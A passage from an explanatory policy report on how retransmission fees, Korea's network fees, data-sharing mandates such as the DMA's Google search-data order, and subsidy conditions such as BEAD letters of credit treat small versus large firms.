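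Fees grew by 77 per cent in the first year of that period and 16 per cent in the last. Total payments have almost stopped growing because people are cancelling cable. In the FCC's sample, subscriber numbers fell by 10 per cent in 2023, so total payments rose by only 3.6 per cent.

Competition between distributors probably explains part of the growth. Most households can now buy television from at least three cable or satellite companies, so a customer who loses a favourite station can easily switch. A blackout therefore costs a cable company more than it would cost a monopoly, which raises L and with it the fee.

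### Why small cable companies paid more

The formula counts both sides' losses per subscriber, so it does not by itself explain why a small cable company would pay more per subscriber than a large one. The FCC says a station wants a deal with a large company more because it brings a bigger total payment and a bigger audience. But the large company also has more subscribers to lose. Its size lowers the fee per subscriber only if the station's loss from a blackout grows faster than the number of subscribers affected.

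That is plausible in advertising. A station that loses 1 per cent of its viewers can probably keep all its advertisers, while one that loses 30 per cent may lose some advertisers entirely. If a is $1 per subscriber for a large cable company and 20 cents for a small one, and L is $5 for both, the large company pays $2 per subscriber and the small one $2.40. Boyers, who runs a small cable business, told Congress that large broadcasters "simply don't care" if systems like hers don't carry them, and that some of the smallest companies had stopped selling television entirely.

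The FCC's figures show a large gap in 2019 and a much smaller one in 2023. ACA Connects, the small operators' trade association, took the earlier figures from an FCC report, and TV Technology's *ACA to FCC* gives them. Telecompetitor dates them to 2019.

| Year | Small operators, per subscriber | Large operators, per subscriber | Extra paid by small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $178.13 | $124.67 | 43% |
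| 2023 | $279.85 | $267.93 | 4% |

The 2023 difference is not statistically significant. The comparison over time is also imperfect. The FCC now defines a small operator as one with fewer than 500,000 subscribers nationwide, to match a rule it made in 2020, and it may have used a different threshold before. Still, a change in definition alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 43 to 4 per cent.

Small operators look much worse off when fees are measured per station. The FCC reports that in 2023 they paid $3.48 per subscriber per month for each station, a third more than the $2.62 large operators paid, and the difference is statistically significant. However, both groups carried about ten stations on average, and dividing the average total fee per subscriber by the average number of stations gives a gap of only about 5 per cent. The larger gap probably comes from averaging each system's own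 fee per station, which gives a lot of weight to systems that pay for only a few stations. That gap is some evidence of a continuing disadvantage, but a small operator's total bill in 2023 was close to what a large one paid for the same number of subscribers.

### When two stations have one owner

Station owners merged while fees were rising. The American Television Alliance (2025), which lobbies for cable and satellite companies, reports that the five largest groups owned 128 stations in 2011 and 692 in 2024, and that the average monthly fee per subscriber rose from $1.47 to $21.71 over the same years. These figures do not show whether the mergers raised fees, rising fees encouraged the mergers, or neither.

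The bargaining model shows why a merger could raise fees and when it would not. Suppose two stations in the same city each lose 50 cents of advertising per subscriber in a blackout, and the cable company loses $2 per subscriber if either station is blacked out. Each station can charge 75 cents, or $1.50 for the pair. If one company buys both, it can threaten to withdraw them together.

| Cable company's loss if both go dark | Fee for the pair with separate owners | Fee for the pair with one owner |
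|---|---|---|
| $6 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| $4 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

Losing both stations might cost the cable company $6 if most customers would put up with one missing station but leave over two. It might cost only $3 if the customers who care about television would have left after the first blackout anyway. So the effect of a merger depends on whether losing both stations costs the company more than twice as much as losing one.

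Nexstar and its opponents are now arguing about a nearly identical issue. In March 2026 Nexstar completed its purchase of TEGNA, another large station owner, for about $6.2 billion. Nexstar would own more than one station affiliated with the "Big Four" networks (ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC) in 31 local markets. The satellite company DirecTV and a group of states sued.

Nexstar's economist, Mark Israel, argued that cable and satellite companies want all four networks in their packages. In his view, the stations complement each other rather than compete for a place, which is closer to the bottom row of the table. The trial judge disagreed, finding no evidence that a distributor must carry all four. He accepted that Nexstar could get higher fees by threatening to black out two or three stations at once, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar-TEGNA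 Merger Integration*. After the merger, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in the affected markets would be between 3,361 and 7,422. On 17 April, the judge ordered Nexstar to keep TEGNA separate until the trial.

The FCC had approved the same merger a month earlier. It treated higher fees as a harm to distributors and saw no evidence that distributors would pass the increase on to their customers, but the judge expected them to. The FCC also thought that requiring separate owners would eventually close at least one news organisation in these markets, while the judge cited studies and Nexstar's own record of merging newsrooms as evidence that local news would get worse if the merger went ahead.

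Neither view is final. An appeals court heard Nexstar's challenge to the order on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*), and the trial is set for July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

Stations may be able to bargain together without merging. In a separate lawsuit, DirecTV accuses Nexstar of coordinating fees with two other station owners, Mission and White Knight. The Supreme Court let that case continue in October, according to *Supreme Court rejects Nexstar bid to end DIRECTV retrans lawsuit* (Keys, 2026).

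### What else drove the mergers

Nexstar says it needs scale to survive. More than half of the fees that local stations collect go to the national networks, which keep raising what they charge the stations for programmes. Cable, satellite and similar services lost nearly 60 per cent of their subscribers between 2013 and 2025. Broadcast television's share of viewing fell to a record low of 18.5 per cent in 2025.

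A company that owns television stations has reasons to merge even if it gains no power over cable companies. It can spread the cost of a news bureau over more stations and bargain harder with the networks. American newspapers have also merged into large chains, without any right to retransmission fees. The 1992 Act is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of consolidation among stations, and nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

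But the fees could still have encouraged consolidation. If a large group can charge $3 for a station whose current owner gets $2, the station is worth more to the group, which can outbid a smaller buyer. The networks then take part of the extra dollar, so some of the benefit goes to companies even larger than Nexstar.

Communications Daily's *Competition and Access Remain Strong in Broadband Marketplace, Industry Tells FCC* (2024) describes filings in which distributors blamed mergers for rising fees. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) replied that the distributors' trade groups wanted tighter ownership rules to burden a competitor, a strategy Salop and Scheffman called raising rivals' costs. NAB (2024) also points out that cable companies are often much larger than the stations they complain about. Comcast was worth about $90 billion in May 2026 and Nexstar about $6 billion.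 That gap makes it harder to call Nexstar a giant, but it doesn't settle who has more bargaining power, since even Comcast can lose a lot of customers in a blackout.

### Letting small buyers negotiate together

A cable company with too few subscribers to matter to a broadcaster can negotiate jointly with others. A hundred companies with 10,000 subscribers each have a million between them, and a broadcaster that refuses their terms loses all of those viewers. In the model, joint negotiation raises *a* and lowers the fee.

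Competitors that agree on prices usually risk breaking antitrust law. But a 2019 law, the Television Viewer Protection Act, allows companies with no more than 500,000 subscribers each to negotiate through a buying group, and requires large station groups to deal with the buying group in good faith. The National Cable Television Cooperative, which buys programming for small operators, then reached agreements with most of the large broadcasters it approached, including Sinclair, Gray and TEGNA. According to Next TV's *Retrans Buying Group Provisions in TVPA Working, ACA Connects Says*, the cooperative failed only with Nexstar. The good-faith rule requires broadcasters to negotiate, but they can still refuse the price.

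ACA Connects said that the deals had better terms and had surely lowered prices for some of the smallest operators, but that they could not "meaningfully narrow" the gap with large operators. It seems to have been too pessimistic about the gap, since later FCC figures show that fees per subscriber rose by 57 per cent for small operators and 115 per cent for large ones between 2019 and 2023. ACA Connects had an interest in telling the regulator that the problem remained.

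Buying groups may explain why the small operators' fees rose more slowly, but not why the large operators' fees doubled. Much of the gap closed because large cable companies lost their discount. A buying group can protect small firms from paying more than large ones without making the price low for anyone. The 24 small Australian publishers that negotiated together with a platform used the same approach as sellers.

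### South Korea's charge for sending traffic

In American cable, the network owner pays for popular content. South Korea has made payments go in the opposite direction. Until 2016, its three largest internet providers, KT, SK Broadband and LG Uplus, exchanged traffic without charging each other. Government rules then required the sending network to pay the receiving one.

Suppose a video site buys its connection from KT. Each time an SK Broadband customer watches one of the site's videos, KT owes SK Broadband money. KT can pass that cost on to the site or stop trying to win video sites as customers. Providers therefore have less reason to compete for websites that send a lot of data.

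Facebook kept copies of its content on KT's network, so after the change KT had to pay for the traffic that went from there to customers of KT's competitors. The companies were soon arguing about who should bear the charges, and during the dispute Facebook sent some users' traffic through foreign servers, which slowed its service for them. The regulator fined Facebook in 2018, but the courts later cancelled the fine.

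The network operators have a reasonable complaint too. SK Broadband said Netflix's traffic on its network had grown 24-fold between May 2018 and September 2021, and that somebody had to pay for the extra capacity. Korean companies such as Naver already paid network fees, so the operators thought Netflix wanted an exemption that its local competitors did not have. In 2021 a Seoul court rejected Netflix's claim that it owed SK Broadband nothing. The two companies settled in 2023 without disclosing the terms.

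A charge on traffic falls most heavily on firms that send a lot of data for each dollar they earn, whatever their size. It may put a free video service out of business but barely affect a small text-based site. Large firms are still better able to fight the charge or negotiate. Most start-ups could not have afforded the three years Netflix spent in court.

The best-known service affected was also a large one. Twitch, the live video service that Amazon owns, limited its video quality in Korea in 2022 and closed there in February 2024. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that network fees were ten times higher in Korea than in most other countries. That is the company's own figure, and Twitch was losing money overall, so the fees may not have been the only reason it left. Its departure removed a large competitor, which left more room for the established Korean service AfreecaTV and for a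 new service that Naver, itself a large company, had just launched.

### Carriage and payment in AI

An AI company that controls access to customers can resemble a cable company. It may sell other developers' models through its cloud service, or let its assistant use other firms' software, while competing with them. A duty to carry their products would help a small developer that the company would otherwise drop. If developers could also demand payment for being carried, those that customers would miss most could charge the highest fees, and an unknown developer would get little or nothing.

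The same distinction applies to publishers that bargain with platforms. A newspaper that readers would miss can charge a platform for its articles, while a new local site may care more about appearing there at all.

Must-carry might be more expensive for AI than it was for cable in the Turner case. Once a cable company has given a station a channel, an extra viewer costs it practically nothing. An AI model uses computing power for every question, so a cloud company that had to run every developer's model for free could face a very large bill. It would have to charge for computing, and usage charges would be hardest on developers with expensive models and little revenue, much as Korea's network fees were hardest on free video.

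A small AI developer that a cloud company turns away can still sell through its own website or another cloud. A small television station in 1992 mostly lacked such an alternative. Households with cable often had no working aerial, so a station that lost its place on the cable system lost those viewers. A carriage duty would help small AI developers most where customers rarely look beyond the products already built into their phones or office software.

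## Laws that force firms to share data

A place on a cable system or a phone's home screen helps a small firm reach customers, but its product may still be worse than an established rival's because the rival has more data to improve its own. Data-access mandates require a firm to share data with its users, its rivals or other third parties. They are usually meant to help challengers by removing this advantage, but a large challenger may be able to do far more with the data than a small one.

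Much of the cost of receiving data is fixed, like the cost of complying with a privacy law, but the benefit grows with the number of users. Suppose a law entitles every search company to the same data from the market leader. Receiving it costs €3 million a year, including the price, secure storage and audits, and improves a company's search results enough to earn an extra 50 cents per user. A company with 50 million users would gain a net €22 million a year, while one with 50,000 would pay €3 million for an improvement worth €25,000. The figures are invented, but real recipients differ in size by at least this much. A law can lower the cost, but it has less control over the gain per user, which depends on whether the company has the engineers and computing power to learn from the data.

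### Who has to share

A law can impose the duty to share data on every firm or only on the dominant one. A universal duty gives the incumbent access to entrants' data too, but entrants usually gain more from the exchange because each extra batch of data tends to be less useful to a firm than the one before. Suppose that a search engine's quality rises by one point whenever its data grows tenfold. An entrant has 10 million searches, the incumbent has 90 million, and the law makes them pool everything. The entrant gains a full point, and the incumbent gains log₁₀(100/90), or about 0.05 points.

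The entrant would still do better if only the incumbent had to share. It would gain just as much, keep its own data private and avoid building a system to deliver it. Laws that require every firm to share also rarely pool all the data. They normally cover only customers who ask for their data to be shared, and people may be more willing to send their data to a famous company than to one they have never heard of.

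### The right to take data elsewhere

The GDPR's right to data portability lets people in the EU ask a company for the personal data they provided to it, in a machine-readable format, and take the data to another company. Firms of every size must comply, normally within a month and free of charge. Regulators interpret "provided" to include a person's search history, but not the conclusions the company drew from it.

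The GDPR's right to data portability has had little visible effect on competition. The European Commission concluded in its 2020 review of the law that the potential of portability was still not fully used.

The law's design explains much of this. The GDPR does not require companies to accept the data or to keep their systems compatible with each other's. Wong and Henderson (2019), in *The right to data portability in practice*, sent 230 requests to a wide range of organisations and received data in many different file formats, not all of which met the legal requirements. A start-up that wanted to import people's data would have had to write software for each format. A copy that arrives after a month is also useless to a service that needs current information, and one person's search history is almost no help to a search engine in predicting what other people want. People who move their photos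 to a new social network may also find that their friends are still on the old one.

Because few people use this right, it is unlikely to have entrenched any firm, but it did give small firms one more duty to comply with. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law for gatekeepers, has a stricter version that does not apply to small firms. It requires gatekeepers to provide continuous, real-time access to a user's data, but a firm that wants to receive the data still has to persuade users one at a time.

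### What open banking achieved

Open banking rules placed one duty on all banks and a stricter one on the largest. From January 2018, an EU directive on payments required banks to open customers' online payment accounts to authorised companies if the customer agreed. The banks could not charge for this access or insist on a contract. In the UK, the competition authority also ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build and pay for a common technical interface, so a start-up no longer had to write different software for each one.

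Customers used open banking much more than GDPR portability, and the UK had more than 10 million users by 2024. The receiving company gets current data through a live connection, and one customer's bank records are useful on their own. A lender can use them to judge whether that customer will repay a loan, even if none of the lender's other customers use the same bank.

The best evidence that a data mandate increased entry comes from open banking. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina et al., 2024) found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies and that venture capital investment in fintech firms rose after adoption. Some of that rise may have had another cause, since countries where consumers already trusted such firms were more likely to adopt the policy. British data gave more direct evidence that open banking increased competition as intended, by helping small businesses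 form new borrowing relationships with fintech lenders.

New lenders can enter without displacing the big banks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority put the four largest banks' share of personal current accounts at 64 per cent in 2021, compared with 68 per cent in 2018. App-based banks such as Monzo were growing anyway, so open banking may explain little of that small decline.

The access was also expensive to provide. The European Commission's 2023 review of the directive put the one-off cost of the interfaces at about €2.2 billion. Small banks also had to comply, but the British order placed the most demanding technical work on the nine largest banks, which could best afford it.

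Banks complained that they had to share data with technology companies that had no obligations to them in return. In 2023, for instance, Apple began using open banking to show British customers their bank balances in its Wallet app, while it still kept banks' own apps from using the iPhone's contactless payment chip. The banks were protecting their own position, but they were right that the arrangement was one-sided, because a technology company can combine bank records with data it collects from a customer's phone, and banks have no equivalent access to that phone data.

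Whether this counts as entrenchment depends on the market. Open banking could bring banks more competition in lending if Apple used the data to offer cheaper loans. At the same time, it could make Apple harder to challenge in phones if the data made customers less willing to give up their iPhones.

### Shutting gatekeepers out

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, addresses the banks' complaint in a different field by denying access to the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The owner of a connected product, such as a car or a tractor, can tell the company holding the product's data to share them with another firm, like an independent repair shop, but not with a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper also may not pay the owner to hand over the data, and a firm that receives the data may not pass them on to a gatekeeper.

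The Act also favours small firms by exempting most small manufacturers from the duty to share and by capping small recipients' fees at the cost of making the data available.

But the exclusion limits the owner's choice. A driver who wants to send the car's data to Google because it offers the best service cannot use the Act to do so. Google can still get the data through an ordinary contract with the manufacturer, and it can offer more in return than a start-up can. The exclusion also applies only to companies with gatekeeper status, so a developer that leads the AI market without that status could receive data under the Act, as the repair shop can.

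### Europe's order to share Google's searches

Article 6(11) of the DMA applies to gatekeepers that run a search engine, and Google is the only one. Google must give other search engines data on what people search for, which results they see and in what order, and what they click. It must offer this data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and anonymise the searchers' personal data.

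Google's share of European search exceeds 90 per cent. Its data matter most for unusual searches, since any search engine can find Facebook for someone who types "facebook". Aurélien Mähl of the search engine DuckDuckGo cites a comparison from the US antitrust case against Google (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Of 3.7 million distinct phrases people searched for on Google or Bing over seven days, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4 per cent only on Bing. The court in that case also found that Bing would need 17.5 years to gather as much data as Google collects in 13 months.

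Google began licensing a dataset in March 2024, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports no meaningful uptake. This was largely because of the privacy filter. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The filter removed 90 to 100 per cent of distinct queries, including nearly all the rare ones that competitors lacked.

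The price was another obstacle. *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), a legal analysis of the Commission's draft measures, reports that Google asked for €3 per 1,000 distinct queries in each country, every quarter. A file of a billion distinct queries would have cost €3 million a quarter before discounts.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission replaced these terms with its own. It did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine.

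| | Google's first offer | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Queries included | Those that 30 signed-in users typed identically | Those with no rare terms and of ordinary length |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days, otherwise as fresh as Google's own where feasible |
| Price | €3 per 1,000 distinct queries, with discounts | Google's extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return |
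| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years for each recipient |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer search |

The Commission's new filter examines the terms in a query instead of the whole query. Google's filter would have dropped "can you freeze chickpeas in tahini" because hardly anyone has typed it, but the Commission's filter should keep it because every term in it is common. The new filter would still remove a query containing a password or a private person's full name and address.

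### Why recipients face strict tests

Sharing search records can expose people's identities even when their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. The New York Times soon identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches.

AOL's user numbers linked all of a user's searches. The Commission requires Google to break that link and to remove exact times. Google must also make the remaining details less precise until each searcher is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The draft that *Rolling with the Punches* analyses set the minimum at 50.

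These technical steps leave some risk, so the Commission also relies on contracts. A recipient must keep the data in a separate environment and may not combine them with other datasets or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor inspects each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then at least once a year.

Anonymisation protects only the person who searched, so a footballer's name can remain in the data if somebody searched for it. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, pointed out in a letter to the Commission that the GDPR still applies to such information and that each recipient is responsible for complying with it.

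It would be hard to excuse small recipients from the security rules, because a leak from a company with 20 employees would expose the same searches as a leak from Microsoft. But the smaller company must pay for the same kinds of safeguards out of much lower revenue. It also has to commission its first audit before it can examine the larger representative sample of the data. Until then, it can try only a small sample of real data and a synthetic sample.

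The tests of age and size are harder to defend. An applicant's search service must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly EU users over the past year. The applicant must also have offered search in the EU for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. A one-year-old start-up with 60,000 users and €5 million in funding has to wait. So does a three-year-old AI company that added search a year ago, even if it has raised billions, because only companies less than two years old can qualify through funding.

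The Commission reasonably wants to keep out firms that are not serious about search or cannot handle sensitive data. Otherwise, a data broker could set up a token search engine to get the file. But the audit and the required investment plan already test for both problems. Raising €50 million shows that investors like a company, but it is little evidence that the company can keep data secure.

### How the price treats small firms

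The Commission's pricing rule looks generous to entrants because it stops Google from charging them what the data are worth to them. Google may recover only the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital it uses to do so. It may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds, but never for small and medium-sized firms.

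Some of these costs are common to all recipients, however, and the recipients split the recurring ones equally. Suppose these come to €10 million a year and five companies take the data. Each pays €2 million, which is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €2 billion from search and 10 per cent for one that earns €20 million. If five more companies join, each pays only €1 million, so when a small firm declines the data because of the price, the others pay more than if it had joined.

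Splitting these costs according to search revenue would avoid this problem. Google's own earlier price list favoured small firms more, because from 2025 it halved the price for companies with revenue below €50 million. The new rule may still leave small firms better off if the total cost is low enough, but Google doesn't have to finalise its prices until January 2027.

Google also supplies the cost figures. According to Rijo, Mähl objects that recipients face demanding audits while no outside auditor checks Google's costs or its filters. DuckDuckGo wants the data, so it has an interest in tighter supervision of Google, but the concern is sound because overstating its costs would bring Google more money and discourage competitors from taking the data.

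### The court cases

Google must start sharing data under the new terms in January 2027, so no competitor had received the full dataset under them as of early December 2026. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), an article in The News International, reports that Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court in late September and asked for interim measures to suspend it. A suspension could delay sharing further.

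*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's statement that the order would force it to share private search histories without sufficient anonymisation. *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Google also argues users have neither known about the sharing nor consented to it. The word "histories" is misleading, because Google has to separate each person's searches from one another before it shares them. Still, nobody can recall the data after a leak, so a court has good reason to examine the anonymisation before the sharing starts.

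The American remedy came from an antitrust case rather than a law on gatekeepers. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered it to give competitors parts of its search index and data on how users interact with results. Google must also supply them with search results for a limited period, so that they have something to offer while they build their own technology.

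Only a "qualified competitor" can benefit. A company qualifies if it meets data-security standards, accepts audits, poses no risk to national security and shows that it plans to invest and compete in search. The government plaintiffs decide which companies qualify, with advice from a technical committee. There is no minimum number of users or amount of capital, so a promising start-up that fails the European tests could qualify in the United States. However, the start-up cannot know in advance whether officials will find its plan convincing.

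Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), and a complete victory would remove the basis for the data sharing. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are also disputing the details in the trial court. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's claim that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the judge's order.

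The enforcers think the remedy is too weak. In July they asked the appeals court to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Those payments help make Google the search engine already installed on people's devices. A competitor could have excellent data and still struggle to attract enough users to justify the cost of using that data.

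### Does the data go to other giants?

Large companies will probably be among the first to benefit in Europe. Rijo notes that DuckDuckGo and Microsoft's Bing can already use the data, while the smaller European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would have to build the infrastructure first. OpenAI can apply too, because the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions count as search engines.

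*Rolling with the Punches* questions that decision because many chatbots do not really let people search all websites, as EU law requires of a search engine, and because Google's data might widen chatbots' lead over traditional search competitors. The Commission answers that excluding chatbots would let Google extend its advantage in search to its own AI products. The Commission's argument seems stronger, because a chatbot that looks up current facts needs good search results, and Google's Gemini can draw on the best data in the world to find them.

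A made-up example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose that Google's search quality is 90, a large AI developer's is 70 and a small search engine's is 50, and that Google then has to share its data with both. The developer has the computing power to use the data well and rises to 80, while the small engine rises only to 53. Google's lead over its nearest competitor shrinks from 20 points to 10, but the gap between the AI developer and the small engine grows from 20 points to 27.

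Sharing the data with OpenAI adds competition in search. *Rolling with the Punches* puts OpenAI's share of search queries at 2.1 per cent worldwide, so it is far from being an incumbent there. But OpenAI is one of the leaders in AI assistants, and the same data could make it harder for a start-up to catch up in that market. The data would entrench OpenAI only if that disadvantage lasted, and a start-up that met the tests for access could obtain the same data.

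The Commission has limited this second effect. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services and may not train general-purpose AI models on it. OpenAI could therefore improve the system that finds web pages for ChatGPT, but could not train its next model on the searches. When search and the model are parts of one product, an auditor may find it difficult to check whether the company obeys this rule.

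These companies need more than data to attract users. On the same day in July, the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI assistants better access to Android, including voice activation. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that 60 per cent of EU users have an Android device and should see the changes from July 2027. A company whose assistant gains users this way will have more reason to pay for the search data.

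The Commission could have excluded gatekeepers from receiving Google's search data, as the Data Act excludes them from receiving data on cars and tractors. That would have kept out Microsoft, which is a gatekeeper in its other businesses and owns Bing, the competitor with the most experience running a search engine at scale. It might also have hurt smaller companies. DuckDuckGo has long taken many of its results from Bing, so a better Bing would also improve DuckDuckGo, but leave it dependent on Microsoft. With its own access to Google's data, DuckDuckGo could reduce that dependence if it could afford the same share of the common costs as Microsoft.

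## Conditions attached to public subsidies

Google's competitors have to pay for the search data they receive. A government can also help small firms directly, with grants or cheap computing power, but large firms can meet some of the conditions attached to public money much more easily than they can.

Some conditions, such as audits and regular reports, impose fixed compliance costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Other conditions exclude firms outright. A company founded last year can't produce three years of audited accounts or a record of similar projects, and a minimum project size excludes firms that can't finance a project that large. If recipients must buy from approved suppliers, the approval rules can exclude small suppliers even when every recipient is small.

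Matching funds and collateral cost some firms more than others, even though they rise in proportion to the grant, because some firms pay more to raise cash. Suppose a grant requires a $1.9 million guarantee for three years. A small firm has to deposit the full amount with its bank, and raising that money costs it 12 per cent a year, or $684,000 in total. A large company's bank trusts it enough to provide the guarantee without a deposit, for a fee of 1 per cent a year, or $57,000 in total.

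### The letter of credit in American broadband grants

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) has $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet across the United States. States choose the providers that will build the networks, under rules set by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. According to NTIA's *Policy Notice* (2024), a provider had to certify that it had enough money, submit audited accounts and a business plan, and obtain a letter of credit for at least 25 per cent of its grant.

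A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the state if the provider fails to meet its obligations. Most banks wanted cash collateral equal to the letter's full value, according to Bennet (2023), a senator from Colorado. The provider normally also had to pay a quarter of the project's cost itself. If G is the grant, m the provider's share of the project cost and c the letter's share of the grant, the provider needs

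G × (m / (1 − m) + c)

in cash. For a $10 million project with a $7.5 million grant, that is $2.5 million for its share of the cost and $1.875 million for the letter, or $4.375 million altogether. A provider with $1 million in cash could therefore take a grant of at most $1.7 million.

Connect Humanity's *A letter addressed to the NTIA and Department of Commerce* (2023), signed by small providers, state officials and non-profits, estimates that the same project would need slightly more cash, $4.6 million. The signatories warned that the rule could exclude thousands of providers, and that banks were unwilling to issue the $10.6 billion in letters of credit that the whole programme would need. POTs and PANs' *Revisiting the BEAD Letter of Credit* (2023) adds that banks charge interest on a letter of credit as well as holding the collateral.

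Mid-sized providers objected as well as very small firms. ISE Magazine's *Brightspeed and other midsize ISPs say BEAD letter of credit requirement* quotes some that compared BEAD with an earlier federal programme, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund. That programme required a letter of credit for 10 per cent of the award for one year of funding, asked for no matching funds and paid providers in advance.

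But the earlier programme also shows why a government might want more security. The regulator cancelled some of its largest awards because it doubted that relatively small providers could expand so much, according to *From BEAD to Buildout*, an analysis by ACLP, a research institute at New York Law School. A letter of credit protects taxpayers if a provider fails to deliver, but it tests whether the provider can set aside cash, which is only loosely related to whether it can build a network.

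### What the government changed

In October 2023, NTIA's *Notice of Programmatic Waiver* (2023) let providers get the letter of credit from certain credit unions, or replace it with a performance bond, in which an insurer or similar company guarantees the work. The bond had to cover the whole grant, but Connect Humanity had argued that bonds tie up much less of a provider's capital than letters of credit do. States could also reduce the letter's value as construction progressed, for example to 10 per cent of the grant once the provider had reached 80 per cent of the homes and businesses.

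Providers could also start with a letter for only 10 per cent of the grant if the state reimbursed their spending at least every six months. How much this helps depends on how often the state pays. Suppose the $10 million project takes two years and the provider spends at a steady rate. Just before the last payment, the provider has spent all of its $2.5 million share, still has its collateral at the bank and is waiting for the state to reimburse its latest costs.

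| Letter of credit | When the state pays | Own share | Collateral | Awaiting repayment | Most cash needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | In advance | $2.5 million | $1.88 million | None | $4.38 million |
| 25% | Every six months | $2.5 million | $1.88 million | $1.88 million | $6.25 million |
| 10% | Every six months | $2.5 million | $0.75 million | $1.88 million | $5.13 million |
| 10% | Every month | $2.5 million | $0.75 million | $0.31 million | $3.56 million |

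Reducing the letter from 25 to 10 per cent saves the provider $1.1 million, and moving from six-monthly to monthly payments saves it another $1.6 million. A state could therefore help small providers a great deal by paying them promptly, without giving up any security.

NTIA's 2024 notice let towns and other public bodies, some of which cannot legally obtain a letter of credit, offer other security, such as a deposit in escrow or a letter obtained by a project partner. The exemption required a legal or practical obstacle "other than lack of financial capacity", so it did not help small companies whose only obstacle was a shortage of cash. NTIA's *Notice of Programmatic Waiver* (2025) widened the choice of banks and credit unions again.

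### Who won the broadband money

ACLP identified 519 recipients in the states' final proposals, with awards totaling $19.3 billion. It compared the number of locations each provider would add with the number that provider already served.

| Growth in the provider's territory | Providers | Awards | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 80 | $5.11 billion | 27% |
| 1% to 10% | 201 | $5.10 billion | 26% |
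| 10% to 50% | 85 | $2.66 billion | 14% |
| 50% to 100% | 18 | $1.03 billion | 5% |
| 100% or more | 24 | $2.58 billion | 13% |
| Unknown | 111 | $2.80 billion | 15% |

Large companies did well, with Comcast's Xfinity winning $1.68 billion and AT&T $1 billion. But Shawnee Telephone Company, which served fewer than 15,000 locations, won $784 million to reach another 139,000. Its award was larger than that of the satellite service Starlink. Brightspeed, one of the providers that had objected to the letter of credit, won $558 million.

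The financial conditions did not keep all small providers out. The figures leave out providers that never applied, so they can't show how many the conditions did keep out. A small territory is also an imperfect sign of a small firm. Amazon's satellite business is in the "unknown" row because ACLP could not match it to existing coverage. In June 2025 the government also dropped the programme's preference for fibre, which helped satellite companies regardless of the rules on collateral.

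A provisional award doesn't guarantee that a provider will get the money. Telecompetitor's *How Texas' final BEAD subgrantee contracts compare with provisional awards* lists five provisional winners missing from the state's final list, including Astound, which had expected $166 million, and Amazon.

Large winners can also try to renegotiate the conditions. StateScoop reports that SpaceX, which owns Starlink, asked states to exempt it from parts of the programme's performance, payment and reporting rules. It also wanted half of its roughly $733.5 million paid in advance, according to Fierce Network's *SpaceX now wants to alter BEAD performance requirements*. NTIA answered that agreements with providers could not alter the programme's rules, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA responds to SpaceX BEAD rider* (2026). A provider with a $2 million grant would have little reason to expect 50 states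 to consider its own terms.

### The recipient and the final beneficiary

A firm that receives a subsidy may not keep much of it. A small broadband provider spends its grant on cable, equipment and construction crews. An AI start-up with a computing grant passes most of the money to a cloud company, which in turn buys chips. A programme can therefore support hundreds of small developers and still send most of its money to a few large suppliers.

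Receiving the money is also different from profiting from it. A cloud company that earns $10 million from subsidised customers and spends $9 million serving them gains only $1 million. It gains more if the subsidy lets it raise its prices. In a competitive market, a small subsidy of S per hour of computing raises the supplier's price by about

S × d / (d + s)

where d measures how strongly customers respond to price and s how strongly suppliers do. Suppose the subsidy is $1 an hour and d is 1. If suppliers can easily add capacity, with s at 3, the price rises by 25 cents and developers keep the other 75. If chips are scarce and s is only 0.25, the price rises by 80 cents and developers keep 20.

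### India's subsidised computing

The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the cost of computing for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. In March 2026 it had 38,231 AI chips available at about ₹65 an hour each, according to Lokmat Times (2026). At that price, using 1,000 chips for 90 days would cost a developer about ₹140 million. Agreeing a low price with suppliers should also stop them from raising prices to capture the subsidy.

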